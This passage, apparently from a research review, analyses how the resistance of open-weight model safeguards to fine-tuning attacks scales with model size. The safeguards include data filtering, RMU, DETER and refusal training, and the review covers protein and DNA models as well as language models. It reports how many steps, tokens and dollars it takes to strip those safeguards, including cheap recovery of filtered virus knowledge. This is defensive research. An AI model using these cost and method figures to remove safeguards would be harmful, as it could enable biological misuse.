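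Here p is the probability that the answer will be safe. A measures how concentrated the model's choice of next token is in safe answers, and B measures the same for unsafe ones. Each is 1 when the model always picks the same token and close to 0 when it spreads its choice over many. If p is 0.9, B is 0.1 and every refusal continues with the same word, so A is 1, the force is −0.89. If refusals are spread evenly over ten words, A falls to 0.1 and the force is only −0.08. A safeguard consisting of one stock refusal would then be especially easy to reverse.

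Parameter count doesn't appear in this formula either. In the full version, it could matter through a term for how much training on one text changes the model's predictions on another. The experiments by Huang and colleagues fit the predicted effect of narrowness. If these results are right, two models of the same size could differ greatly in tamper resistance because one had learned more varied refusals.

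### Sample efficiency

The most plausible reason for S to fall as N grows is that larger models learn more from each example. Kaplan and colleagues reported this for pretraining in 2020, and both Wan and colleagues and Bowen and colleagues cite it as a possible explanation for their findings. Bowen and colleagues also leave open the possibility that refusals in particular are easier to remove from larger models. They suggest checking whether the trend with size is stronger for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour. Their data tend to support the first explanation, since larger models also learned more of the political bias, which doesn't depend on removing refusals.

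Research on ordinary fine-tuning gives this idea a mathematical form. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much data pretraining is worth. They compared a pretrained model with one of the same size trained from scratch, and counted the extra data the second one would need to reach the same loss. When fine-tuning data was scarce, this transferred data followed a power law:

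transferred data ∝ Dᵃ × Nᵇ

where D is the amount of fine-tuning data and *a* and *b* are constants. Pretraining in effect multiplies the fine-tuning dataset, and the multiplier grows with the size of the model.

This leads to a step exponent under three strong assumptions: pretraining supplies nearly all the data the attacker needs, the total needed is the same at every size, and each example is used once. Dᵃ × Nᵇ then stays constant, so D shrinks in proportion to N^(−b/a) as N grows. With a fixed number of tokens per step, the step count shrinks at the same rate, so s = −b/a. For example, s is −0.5 if *b* is half of *a*, and −2 if *b* is twice *a*. In the second case, an attack on a model ten times larger takes a tenth as much compute.

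The formula gives the amount of data a model needs, not the number of updates, and a model can train on the same data many times. The total needed may also change, because the target rises with model size if the attacker wants the larger model to perform as well as it would without the safeguard. Hernandez and colleagues believe the exponents reflect how general the model is and how close the two kinds of text are, so there is no single value for all safeguards.

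That closeness probably matters more for data filtering than for refusal training. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses the term "transfer gap" for what a model must still learn from fine-tuning data, however much pretraining it has had. When the gap is small, a little fine-tuning is enough. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so the gap should be small at any size. If a developer has filtered out a subject, the gap could be large, and a bigger model would still need much of the missing text. But larger models may also narrow the gap. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that they did so consistently when moving from synthetic to real data. It also reports that pretraining helps fine-tuning most when data is scarce, as it often is for attackers.

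Sample efficiency is therefore a good reason to expect a negative s, especially where the model already has most of the knowledge the attacker wants. It doesn't show whether s is closer to −0.1, where the cost of an attack grows almost in proportion to model size, or to −1, where it doesn't grow at all.

### What else differs between released models

Comparing released models isolates the effect of size only if the models are otherwise alike. Models from different developers also differ in their pretraining data, their post-training and how the developer tuned both. In TamperBench, post-trained Qwen3 models scored lower after tampering than versions with pretraining only, while post-trained Llama 3 models scored higher. A sample with small models from one company and large models from another could show a trend that has nothing to do with size.

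Comparing models within one family reduces confounding but doesn't eliminate it. A developer may train the larger models on more text, distil the smaller ones from a larger one, or put more effort into the safety training of its flagship. Any of these could make S rise or fall with N. Staying within a family also leaves few models to compare. Bowen and colleagues had 24 models in eight series, an average of three per series.

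Random variation makes small trends hard to detect. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on seven chat models given the same harmless fine-tuning, with three repeats that differed only in their random seed. The share of harmful requests a model complied with typically varied by 5 percentage points between repeats, and once by 26. In 4 of 40 pairings of model and dataset, some repeats counted as having weakened refusals and others did not. One maths dataset weakened refusals in only one model, which had 13 billion parameters. Refusals weakened less in the only mixture-of-experts model than in the rest, but one such model is not enough to tell whether its total size, its active size or its developer's training was responsible.

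Most of these problems go away when researchers train the models themselves and vary only their size and the matching amount of data. Glarou and Jaggi did this for suppression during pretraining, and the highest fine-tuning difficulty they found increased with model size. This is the opposite of what the poisoning studies would suggest.

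## Models trained from scratch at several sizes

The most direct way to measure a step exponent is to pretrain models of several sizes, add the same safeguard to each, and see how much fine-tuning it takes to undo it. Rathi and Radford did this in January 2026 with models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi followed in November with four sizes from 113 million to 1.03 billion.

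Both teams used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because even small models learn enough of it to measure. At each size they pretrained one unfiltered model on a large collection of educational web pages, with about 20 tokens per parameter, and made other versions with safeguards. They fine-tuned each safeguarded model on medical research articles until it predicted unseen articles as well as the unfiltered model of the same size. They measured resistance by the number of fine-tuning tokens this took. They searched for the fastest attack on each model separately, which avoids the false trends that come from reusing one attack at every size.

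The attacker's target gets harder to reach as models grow, because a larger unfiltered model predicts medical text better. The exponents therefore apply to an attacker who wants to recover everything the larger model could have learned. An attacker who wants only a fixed level of skill would probably find larger models easier to attack than the exponents imply.

### Slow learning in pretraining and resistance to fine-tuning

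Rathi and Radford report that, at 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering slows a model's learning of medicine during pretraining 7,000-fold. The filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When the amount of text grows in proportion to the parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so the equivalent unfiltered model is about 84 times smaller, with about 22 million parameters. Document filtering slowed learning about 30-fold, so its unfiltered equivalent has about 330 million parameters. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

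The fine-tuning test found much smaller differences between safeguards, so an attacker does not need 7,000 times as much fine-tuning. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as one safeguarded with RMU. A model that could read medical words in pretraining but not learn to predict them (loss masking) needed 3 times as many as the RMU model, and one that saw a placeholder instead of those words (token removal) needed 13 times as many.

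The two measures differ because the loss at release poorly predicts how long recovery takes. The RMU model began fine-tuning with a medical loss three times as high as the token-removal model's, but most of the gap disappeared within a couple of steps. Glarou and Jaggi found a clearer case in two 113-million-parameter versions of DETER that differed only in how training kept its running averages of past gradients. Their medical losses began 0.47 and 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, but they needed almost the same amount of fine-tuning, 1.66 and 1.62 times as much as filtering alone.

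Rathi and Radford report how resistance changes with model size only as a share of pretraining compute. On that measure, every safeguard weakened as models grew, and RMU weakened fastest. If the number of fine-tuning tokens an attacker needs grows as N^s, where N is model size, their share of pretraining changes as N^(s − 1), which falls whenever s is below 1. The number of tokens needed could therefore have risen, stayed the same or fallen as models grew.

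The steeper decline implies a lower s for RMU than for filtering. Part of the difference may arise because Rathi and Radford used the same RMU settings at every size. Glarou and Jaggi, who adjusted RMU for each size, point out that the typical magnitude of internal representations varies between models, so the same setting is a stronger intervention in one model than in another.

### Token counts at four sizes

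Glarou and Jaggi give the actual token counts, so we can calculate step exponents from them. Every fine-tuning step used the same number of tokens, which means that steps and tokens have the same exponent. Taking only the smallest and largest models, it is

s = ln(S_large / S_small) / ln(N_large / N_small)

For DETER this is ln(2.09 / 0.39) / ln(1,030 / 113) = 1.68 / 2.21 = 0.76. The table shows fine-tuning tokens in millions. Its last column gives a power-law fit to all four sizes, with a 95% interval that assumes the scatter around the fit is random.

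| Safeguard | 113 million | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion | s from end points | s from all four sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.10 (−0.26 to 0.05) |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | −0.06 | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.00) |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.14 (−0.06 to 0.35) |
| DETER (with document filtering) | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 | 0.76 | 0.85 (0.15 to 1.54) |

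Only DETER shows a clear trend. The count for document filtering fell from about three steps to two and a half, at 40,960 tokens per step, and an exponent that depends on half a step is hard to distinguish from zero. The same is true of RMU, which took about four steps at every size.

DETER's rise is large but uneven. Between neighbouring sizes the exponent is 0.27, then 1.44, then 0.41, so most of the growth comes between 224 and 521 million parameters. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once. They repeated the fine-tuning three times but changed only the order of the medical articles, so the repeats don't measure how much results vary between pretraining runs. If the 521-million-parameter model was unusually resistant by chance, pretraining it again could change the trend.

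Results from a second set of DETER models, in which suppression began only after 60% of pretraining, are somewhat reassuring. These models needed 0.47, 0.79 and 1.83 million tokens at the three smaller sizes. The rise is steadier than in the original models, with an exponent of 0.89 compared with 0.92 over the same range.

The choice of optimiser also matters. When Glarou and Jaggi used a different one throughout, document filtering at 113 million parameters withstood 0.27 million tokens of fine-tuning instead of 0.13 million. At 224 million parameters it withstood 0.19 million, which gives an exponent of −0.5, although this is based on only two sizes and one fine-tuning run each. DETER's token count still rose with model size, from 0.53 to 0.64 million, but Glarou and Jaggi had also made the suppression stronger in the larger model.

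### The unit can reverse the verdict

Whether DETER gets stronger or weaker with size depends on the unit. The table compares the smallest and largest models.

| Unit | 113 million | 1.03 billion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning tokens | 0.39 million | 2.09 million | 5.4 times as many |
| Computing operations | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 49 times as many |
| Share of pretraining tokens | 0.017% | 0.010% | 1.7 times smaller |

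The contrast is greater for document filtering. Between the same two models, the token count falls by about a quarter, the compute rises sevenfold, and the share of pretraining shrinks by a factor of 12. A researcher could truthfully report any of these as the effect of scale.

The compute needed to remove a safeguard scales with model size to the power k, where k = 1 + s. Calculated from the smallest and largest models, k is 0.88 for document filtering, 0.94 for document filtering plus RMU, 1.16 for token filtering and 1.76 for DETER. All four are positive, so in this series removing each safeguard took more compute for the largest model than for the smallest. The absolute amounts are negligible, however. At the speed that O'Brien and colleagues achieved in pretraining, one H100 would take about 23 seconds to perform the 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations needed to remove DETER from the largest model.

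The share of pretraining is useful for a different comparison, between removing a safeguard and training a new model without one. It also depends on how long the model was pretrained, which has nothing to do with the safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on about 80 tokens per parameter, four times as many as here. If the same amount of fine-tuning undid a safeguard in both cases, the share would be a quarter as large for the model with the longer pretraining.

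Even the fall in DETER's share is uncertain. The share fell to 0.010% at the second size, rose to 0.015% at the third, and fell again at the largest. It falls with model size only if s is below 1, and DETER's fitted interval for s extends well above 1.

### RMU on filtered and unfiltered models

The two studies seem to disagree about how RMU compares with document filtering. Rathi and Radford found that document filtering withstood 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as RMU, while Glarou and Jaggi found that RMU withstood 1.5 times as much as document filtering at their largest model size.

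The two results probably differ because the teams applied RMU to different models. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model already trained on filtered data, so their RMU figure measures the combined effect of filtering and RMU. Rathi and Radford don't name their starting model, but they present unlearning as an alternative to filtering and never mention filtering the data first. If they started from the unfiltered model, both results fit the same ranking, with RMU alone the weakest, filtering stronger, and filtering followed by RMU a little stronger still.

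Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found the same order for RMU and data filtering. They removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning undid RMU after 13 million biology tokens and data filtering after 85 to 92 million, depending on how strict the filter was.

The studies also differ on how far token filtering outperforms document filtering. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, token removal withstood about nine times as much fine-tuning as document filtering, but in Glarou and Jaggi's it withstood only about twice as much. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter was stricter. It removed a fifth of all tokens, enough to catch 99% of the medical documents in a test set. Rathi and Radford chose a threshold that balanced missed medical documents against wrongly removed ones. With Glarou and Jaggi's classifier, a threshold of that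 kind would have missed 15% of medical documents. A document filter that misses more would make token filtering look better by comparison.

### What matching the loss leaves out

Two and a half fine-tuning steps cover about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The model probably didn't learn medicine from so little text.

Glarou and Jaggi tested how well their models predicted the correct answers to medical questions when each first matched the unfiltered model on research articles, which was the threshold for recovery. The 521-million-parameter model trained with document filtering was no better at medical questions when it reached this threshold. Its loss on the correct answers was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning and 1.54 above it at the threshold.

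The reason may be the style of the text. The attacked model is trained and then tested on research articles, so a few steps can lower its loss by teaching it the vocabulary and layout of journals. The unfiltered model learned medicine from educational web pages and doesn't get this additional training.

The other safeguards behaved differently on the same questions. RMU's excess loss fell from 5.35 to 1.63, about the level that document filtering alone leaves, as one would expect if RMU only hides what the model knows. DETER's fell from 5.33 to 2.32. Glarou and Jaggi also continued the attack on their two largest models to 0.08% of pretraining. At the end, the DETER models were still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered ones, and the gap was wider at 1.03 billion parameters than at 521 million. The token-filtered models finished about level with DETER, even though they had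 reached the threshold much sooner.

Style matters less in the experiment by Shilov and colleagues, because both the unfiltered model and the attacker trained on Wikipedia articles. Filtering withstood at least 85 million tokens of biology, about 700 times as many as Glarou and Jaggi found for a filtered model of similar size. Biology made up about 137 million (3.7%) of the 3.7 billion tokens of pretraining text, so the attacker needed well over half as much biology as the unfiltered model had seen. The two attacks differ in other ways, so style may not explain the whole gap. But if the token count for one kind of safeguard can vary 700-fold between tests, the exponent could easily vary too. The slightly negative exponent for document filtering may largely reflect how quickly models of different sizes adjust to journal articles.

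### Knowledge in removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained a larger series of models, in seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Their general training data included ordinary research papers, which they processed in the same way as the papers on restricted subjects. This controlled for style because a filtered model had already seen the format and lacked only the subject matter.

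The main method studied, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer of the model for every restricted subject. Text on a restricted subject always updates that subject's modules but updates the shared weights only some of the time, so most of the knowledge collects in the modules. The developer can then delete them before releasing the model. A single training run can produce many versions with different subjects removed, whereas filtering requires a new run for each version.

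For the size series, Roland and colleagues kept virology and removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. They then fine-tuned every model on the same amount of text, about half a million tokens for each removed subject, and measured how much of the removed knowledge this restored. They report the result as a compute ratio, where 0.3 means that the model predicts text on the subject as well as the unfiltered model did 30% of the way through its training.

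After fine-tuning, the ratio was high for the smallest filtered models and lower for larger ones, approaching its level before fine-tuning. The results for GRAM were close to those for filtering, as were the results for a third approach, training a model on the general data and then adding a separate adapter for each subject.

This suggests a positive step exponent s for filtering. If the recovery threshold is a ratio that the small models exceed and the large ones don't, then the small models needed at most half a million tokens to reach it and the large ones need more. We can't tell from a fixed budget how many more, so the experiment gives the sign of s but not its value. Roland and colleagues ran three repeats below 2 billion parameters and only one at 2 and 5 billion.

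Much of the trend probably arises because the attacker's target, the unfiltered model, saw more text on the restricted subjects at larger sizes. Such text made up about 1% of pretraining, so the unfiltered model saw some 2.5 million tokens on each subject at 50 million parameters and 250 million at 5 billion. The attacker's half a million tokens was a fifth of that at the smallest size and 1/500 at the largest. Roland and colleagues also suggest that small models improve on every subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which they can learn just as well from filtered text, while more of the improvement in larger models comes from learning the subject itself.

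Shilov and colleagues used a related method, which reserves part of the existing network for the restricted subject and erases that part after training. Their size series covers only models of 8 to 64 million parameters and measures leakage, which is how much the rest of the network learns from restricted text that nobody labelled as such. In one 64-million-parameter model, the remaining weights learned about as much from 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage fell steadily with size, which is encouraging for imperfect filters. But the series did not include fine-tuning attacks, so it shows what the model has learned by release and not how fast an attacker could add the rest.

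### Protein and genomic models

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text, and developers have begun to filter viral sequences out of their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with this filtering at several model sizes. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, and largely preserved performance on other proteins.

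Fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance with at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The researchers estimate that this cost under $80, assuming $4 an hour for an H100. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74, it would cost about $54. They found that the cost rose with model size and could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

A rise in total compute is limited evidence of tamper resistance, because each step takes more compute in a larger model and the total therefore rises whenever s is above −1. The more useful finding for a defender may be that the models needed data on the particular viral family and did not readily generalise from others. Controlling access to that data could then hinder attackers regardless of model size.

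Genomic models have been tested at only one size. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports on Evo2-7B, a DNA model with about 7 billion parameters whose developers excluded certain viruses from its training data. In its tests, the model's predictions on some of the excluded material became as good as on ordinary training data within 50 fine-tuning steps, which took 0.72 H100-hours, or about two dollars of compute. We can't estimate an exponent from one size, but the result shows that filtering can fail quickly even in a model several times larger than most in this section.

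### What DETER's exponent depends on

DETER has the only clearly positive exponent reported as a number. It takes one suppression step for every 50 ordinary ones, which adds only about 2% to pretraining compute. In the main series, its loss on general text was only 0.01 to 0.04 above the unfiltered model's. Document filtering alone lowered that loss by 0.02 to 0.03, because all of the training compute went to the remaining subjects.

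Most of the side effects are in biology, the subject closest to medicine. Loss on biology questions was 0.59 to 1.01 higher than the unfiltered model's with DETER and 0.30 to 0.49 higher with document filtering. A developer who wanted to suppress dangerous biology would face the same problem with closely related useful biology.

Glarou and Jaggi also varied the strength of the suppression. At first, stronger suppression increased resistance a lot and general loss only a little. Beyond a certain point, resistance levelled off while general loss kept rising. Larger models gained more resistance for the same general loss, and their maximum resistance was also higher. This comparison covers only the three smaller sizes, but it is better evidence of a size effect than the main series. A developer can increase resistance by damaging the model more, so a fair comparison has to hold the damage constant.

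In the main series, Glarou and Jaggi changed two settings at 1.03 billion parameters. They reduced DETER's suppression strength from 5 to 3 and raised the proportion of text hidden by token filtering from 15% to 20%. At the lower strength, the DETER model's general loss was only 0.01 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.04 at 521 million parameters. The largest model might well have resisted longer with the original strength, so DETER's exponent may be too low. Token filtering's exponent is probably too high, and it drops from 0.16 to 0.08 without the largest model.

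The larger models also received more suppression, because they trained on more text and the suppression steps came at fixed intervals. The smallest model got about 140 steps and the largest about 1,260. The exponent of 0.76 therefore applies to the whole training recipe, in which suppression increases with model size. But more training against the subject can't be the full explanation, because RMU's resistance didn't increase when Glarou and Jaggi gave it the same increasing amounts of medical text.

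Glarou and Jaggi suggest that larger models separate subjects earlier in training. In a small model, the features that help with medicine may still help with everything else, so suppression damages both. A larger model could lose its medical features and keep the rest. The timing experiments fit this idea. Measured relative to document filtering, suppression from the start of training achieved about 85% of the resistance of a late start at 521 million parameters, and did less harm to biology. At 224 million parameters it achieved only 60%. Glarou and Jaggi have not yet examined the models' internal representations to test this explanation.

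### An exponent with a preregistered interval

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, made a more careful estimate, but for a different threat. The study asked how much compute a defender needs to make a text classifier robust against manipulated inputs. The attacker changes the text the model reads and leaves its weights alone, and the compute measured is the defender's, so the exponent can't stand in for s or k.

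Canale used another team's published data on spam classifiers trained against such attacks. The classifiers came in eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Before examining any results, Canale registered the analysis and the rule for interpreting it. For each run, Canale measured the compute used until the attack succeeded no more than 10% of the time, provided the classifier stayed accurate on ordinary messages. All 16 runs, two for each size, reached that target.

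The defender's compute grew as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. The number of training examples the defender used fell as N^−0.42. The defender's share of pretraining compute fell as N^−0.40, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. As with DETER, the direction of the trend depends on the unit.

The interval for this estimate doesn't account for differences in training length between model sizes. The original team trained the smallest classifiers for 60 rounds and the largest for only five, to keep the compute similar. Among the four smallest sizes, which all had the same number of rounds, the exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. Three other classification tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49.

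In a second preregistered study, Canale fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to correct several kinds of unwanted behaviour. The compute needed to correct false answers scaled with parameter count N as N^−0.05, so it hardly changed with size. For stated preferences such as a wish for power, it scaled as N^0.48. The exponents differed even though the models and fine-tuning method were the same, so there is little reason to expect one exponent for all safeguards.

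Canale also calculates how accurately the effort needed to break a safeguard must be measured at each size to estimate an exponent to within ±0.1. With eight sizes spanning a roughly 160-fold range, the measurements must be accurate to about 19%. For Glarou and Jaggi's four sizes, which span a ninefold range, the same calculation gives about 4%, which is hard to achieve when a safeguard fails after three steps.

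### Sizes and safeguards that nobody has measured

Mistral Large 4 has about 970 times as many total parameters as the largest DETER model, and nearly 50 times as many active ones. No experiment has tested whether the trend continues that far. Even if it followed a power law over that whole range, under the fitted interval for DETER a model 100 times larger could need anywhere from twice to 1,200 times as many steps, which limits the fit's use in cost forecasts.

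Rathi and Radford warn that filtering might stop improving with scale, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a subject from the few passages that the filter misses or from examples in a user's prompt. They call for tests beyond 7 billion parameters. Suppression has a similar weakness, because a large model may still have room to learn from documents the filter misses.

Refusal training and TAR appear to have no series of this kind. Canale's review of how different risks change with scale lists several studies in which fine-tuning easily removes safety training, but none reports a trend with size. Glarou and Jaggi leave a comparison with TAR to future work. Refusal training is hard to study this way because a model has to be able to hold a conversation before it can usefully refuse anything. Rathi and Radford taught their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions.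 They measured how well the models learned when to refuse, but did not test how much fine-tuning would make them stop refusing.

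## Cost projections and the case for a strategic crux

The forum post on open-weight safeguards and biological risk calls the effect of model size on tamper resistance a "strategic crux", meaning that the answer should change what people work on. The post argues that anyone with the weights can undo a safeguard and that AI agents are reducing the engineering skill required, so the remaining use of a safeguard is to make the attack expensive. But computing gets cheaper, and a price that deters someone this year may not deter them in three years. The post therefore treats safeguards as a way to delay attacks while other defences are developed. The length of that delay depends on what the attack costs at release. It also depends on how that cost grows with model size, because the models that matter most for biology may be much larger than the 7-billion-parameter ones in most tests.

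### What three years of protection would require

The post models the circumvention cost as a power law:

C = C₀ × (N / N₀)^k

Here C₀ is the cost at a model size N₀ where a measurement exists, and k is the cost exponent. k is 1 when the step count is the same at every size, above 1 (superlinear scaling) when larger models take more steps, and below 1 (sublinear scaling) when they take fewer.

The post's target is that an attacker with $10,000 still can't afford the attack three years after release. If costs fall by a factor of r each year, the attack has to cost at least $10,000 × r³ at the start. The post tries two values of r. With r = 1.4, for cheaper hardware alone, the attack has to cost about $27,000. With r = 4.2, which adds better training methods, it has to cost about $740,000. The starting point is $200 at 7 billion parameters, the post's estimate for the 10,000 steps in *Deep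 Ignorance*. The required exponent is then

k = log(10,000 × r³ / 200) / log(N / 7 billion)

With r = 1.4, the cost has to rise 137-fold. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size, this takes an exponent of 2.1, so the step count would have to grow almost 14-fold. At 700 billion parameters, a hundredfold increase, an exponent of 1.1 is enough.

The table gives the required exponent for other starting costs too.

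| Cost at 7 billion | 70 billion, r = 1.4 | 700 billion, r = 1.4 | 70 billion, r = 4.2 | 700 billion, r = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| $200 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| $1,000 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| $10,000 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The required exponent depends heavily on the starting cost, which is poorly known. A tenfold error in the starting cost shifts the exponent by 1 at 70 billion parameters and by 0.5 at 700 billion. The $20 row is closer to what 10,000 steps cost at October 2026 prices. The filtered model had not failed after those steps, so the full cost of that attack is higher by an unknown amount. But the short attack with exam questions got the same model past a 60% score for a few cents of compute.

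If the step count stays constant (k = 1), attacking a 700-billion-parameter model would cost $20,000, based on the post's $200 figure. That cost would fall below the $10,000 budget after about two years if r is 1.4, and after six months if r is 4.2. Attacking a 70-billion-parameter model would cost $2,000, which is within the budget on the day of release.

### Measured exponents beside the required ones

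The post's author knew of no published measurements of how tamper resistance scales with model size, for any safeguard or type of model. The post links to a colleague's primer, almost certainly *The Open-Weight Problem* by Kim (2026), which appeared on 18 March, so the post probably dates from that month or later. If so, that claim was slightly out of date. Rathi and Radford had tested filtering and RMU at several model sizes in January, although they reported the fine-tuning only as a share of pretraining compute.

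Since then, Glarou and Jaggi have published token counts for filtering, RMU on filtered models, and suppression, and other researchers have measured how much training it takes to undo filtering in protein models. The statement still appears to hold for refusal training and TAR. The post also said that nobody had rigorously studied scaling laws for tamper resistance, which is still nearly true because the tested models are few and small.

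Purely as an illustration, the next table applies their exponents to the post's $200.

| Safeguard | Measured k | Cost at 70 billion | Cost at 700 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.88 | $1,500 | $11,500 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.94 | $1,700 | $15,000 |
| Token filtering | 1.16 | $2,900 | $42,000 |
| DETER | 1.76 | $11,500 | $660,000 |

None of the four safeguards reaches $27,000 at 70 billion parameters. Token filtering and DETER exceed that amount at 700 billion, but DETER falls just short of the $740,000 needed if costs fall by a factor of 4.2 each year.

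These projections are not reliable forecasts, because they extrapolate a trend from models of about a billion parameters to one nearly 700 times larger and combine it with a $200 price from a different experiment. Among the safeguards covered, only document filtering is the same type as the one tested in that experiment.

DETER shows how much the borrowed price matters, since even a steep exponent does little for a safeguard that starts out very cheap to remove. At 1.03 billion parameters, the fine-tuning that undid it would cost just under two cents. If we start from that figure and keep the exponent of 1.76, the attack costs about $30 at 70 billion parameters and $1,700 at 700 billion, roughly 400 times less than in the table. At 700 billion, the fitted interval for the exponent gives a range of about $30 to $270,000.

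### The falling price of compute

The post took its rates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The hardware rate has barely changed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, and Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66. Using 1.49 instead of the post's 1.4 raises the required exponent at 70 billion parameters from 2.1 to 2.2.

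That rate is based on the purchase price and peak performance of new chips. An attacker would more likely rent chips, and median rents have risen. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the prices that cloud providers post. For chips released between 2020 and 2023, including the H100, the median rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. For the newest chips it rose from $2.12 to $5.45, though part of that rise could come from month-to-month changes in the mix of chips on offer. Newer chips also do more work per hour, so the cost of a given computation may still have fallen.

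GPU prices have moved sharply in both directions in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices as demand for AI models jumped. Late in the year, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. A steady 1.4-fold decline over any particular three years is far from certain. Even if prices didn't fall at all, the post's target would still require an exponent of 1.7 at 70 billion parameters and 0.85 at 700 billion. At 70 billion, the main problem is the low starting cost.

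The other factor in the 4.2 is software progress, which the post puts at threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. At the current hardware rate, tenfold software progress makes r about 15. The required exponents then rise to 5.2 at 70 billion parameters and 2.6 at 700 billion, well above any measured for a safeguard.

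This rate probably shouldn't apply to fine-tuning a released model, though. Epoch AI defines software progress as a fall in the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Someone attacking a released model can't change its design or size, and every token still has to pass through the same weights. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gains it measured to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, and to the switch from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, the design behind current language models. Neither change reduces the compute needed to fine-tune an existing model.

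Some software progress would also help attackers. Epoch AI suspects that most of it comes from better training data, which could benefit an attacker too, and more efficient training code and optimisers would also help. Attack methods improve as well. TAR's developers reported in 2024 that it withstood hundreds of steps, but by February 2026 Rosati and colleagues needed only 66 to break it. Such drops come from someone finding a better attack, and no one has estimated a yearly rate for them. For a fixed model, then, the hardware-only figures are the better starting point, though the cost could fall suddenly at any time. The 4.2 figure applies mainly to the cost of training a new model.

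### The ceiling set by training from scratch

Nobody would pay more to remove a safeguard than to train an equivalent model without one, so the cost of training from scratch limits how much protection any safeguard can give. Software progress lowers that limit.

The post uses the DNA model Evo2 as its example. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, and the post estimates that it cost about $10 million to train. The table shows how long a perfect safeguard would keep out attackers with two different budgets if it made recovering the excluded capability as expensive as training the whole model again.

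| Yearly fall in training cost | Until it drops below $100,000 | Until it drops below $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (hardware only) | 13.7 years | 20.5 years |
| 4.2-fold (the post's combined rate) | 3.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 15-fold (Epoch AI's current best guesses) | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |

The post gives about four and six years for the middle row, slightly longer than its own rate implies. At the fastest rate, even a perfect safeguard on Evo2 would miss the three-year target.

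Some estimates are faster still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls as newer models appear. Its headline figure is an average over capability levels, weighted subjectively. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates four- or fivefold a year, depending on the reference model family, with intervals from 1 or 2 up to 10.

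All of these rates come from language models, and DNA models could follow a different trend. The rates may also overstate what someone with little money can achieve. In one comparison that Epoch AI discusses, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10¹⁶. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that such gains have favoured developers with large amounts of compute. At October 2026 prices, $10,000 buys about 7 × 10²¹ operations, less than a third of what it took to pretrain one *Deep Ignorance* model.

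The true ceiling may also be well below the cost of training from scratch. Most pretraining text has nothing to do with the dangerous subject, as the post points out, and an attacker only needs the part that does. For example, pretraining one of the *Deep Ignorance* models on 550 billion tokens would cost about $31,000 at the October transaction price. The strict filter removed a little over 8% of the documents. If an attacker had to train on the same share of the text to restore the knowledge, it would cost about $2,600. Many of those documents were harmless, so the real figure is probably lower.

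If the starting cost is $2,600 and r is 1.4, meeting the post's target at 70 billion parameters requires an exponent of only about 1.0. A filter that forced attackers to replace everything it removed would therefore come close to the target even if the step count didn't grow. The 10,000-step attack used about 0.05% of the pretraining tokens, so existing tests are still far below either ceiling.

The ceiling also rises with model size, because the cost of training grows with the square of N if developers train larger models on proportionally more text. A safeguard whose removal cost grows with an exponent above 2 would eventually cost more to remove than the model cost to train, and attackers would stop trying to remove it.

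### What the compute bill leaves out

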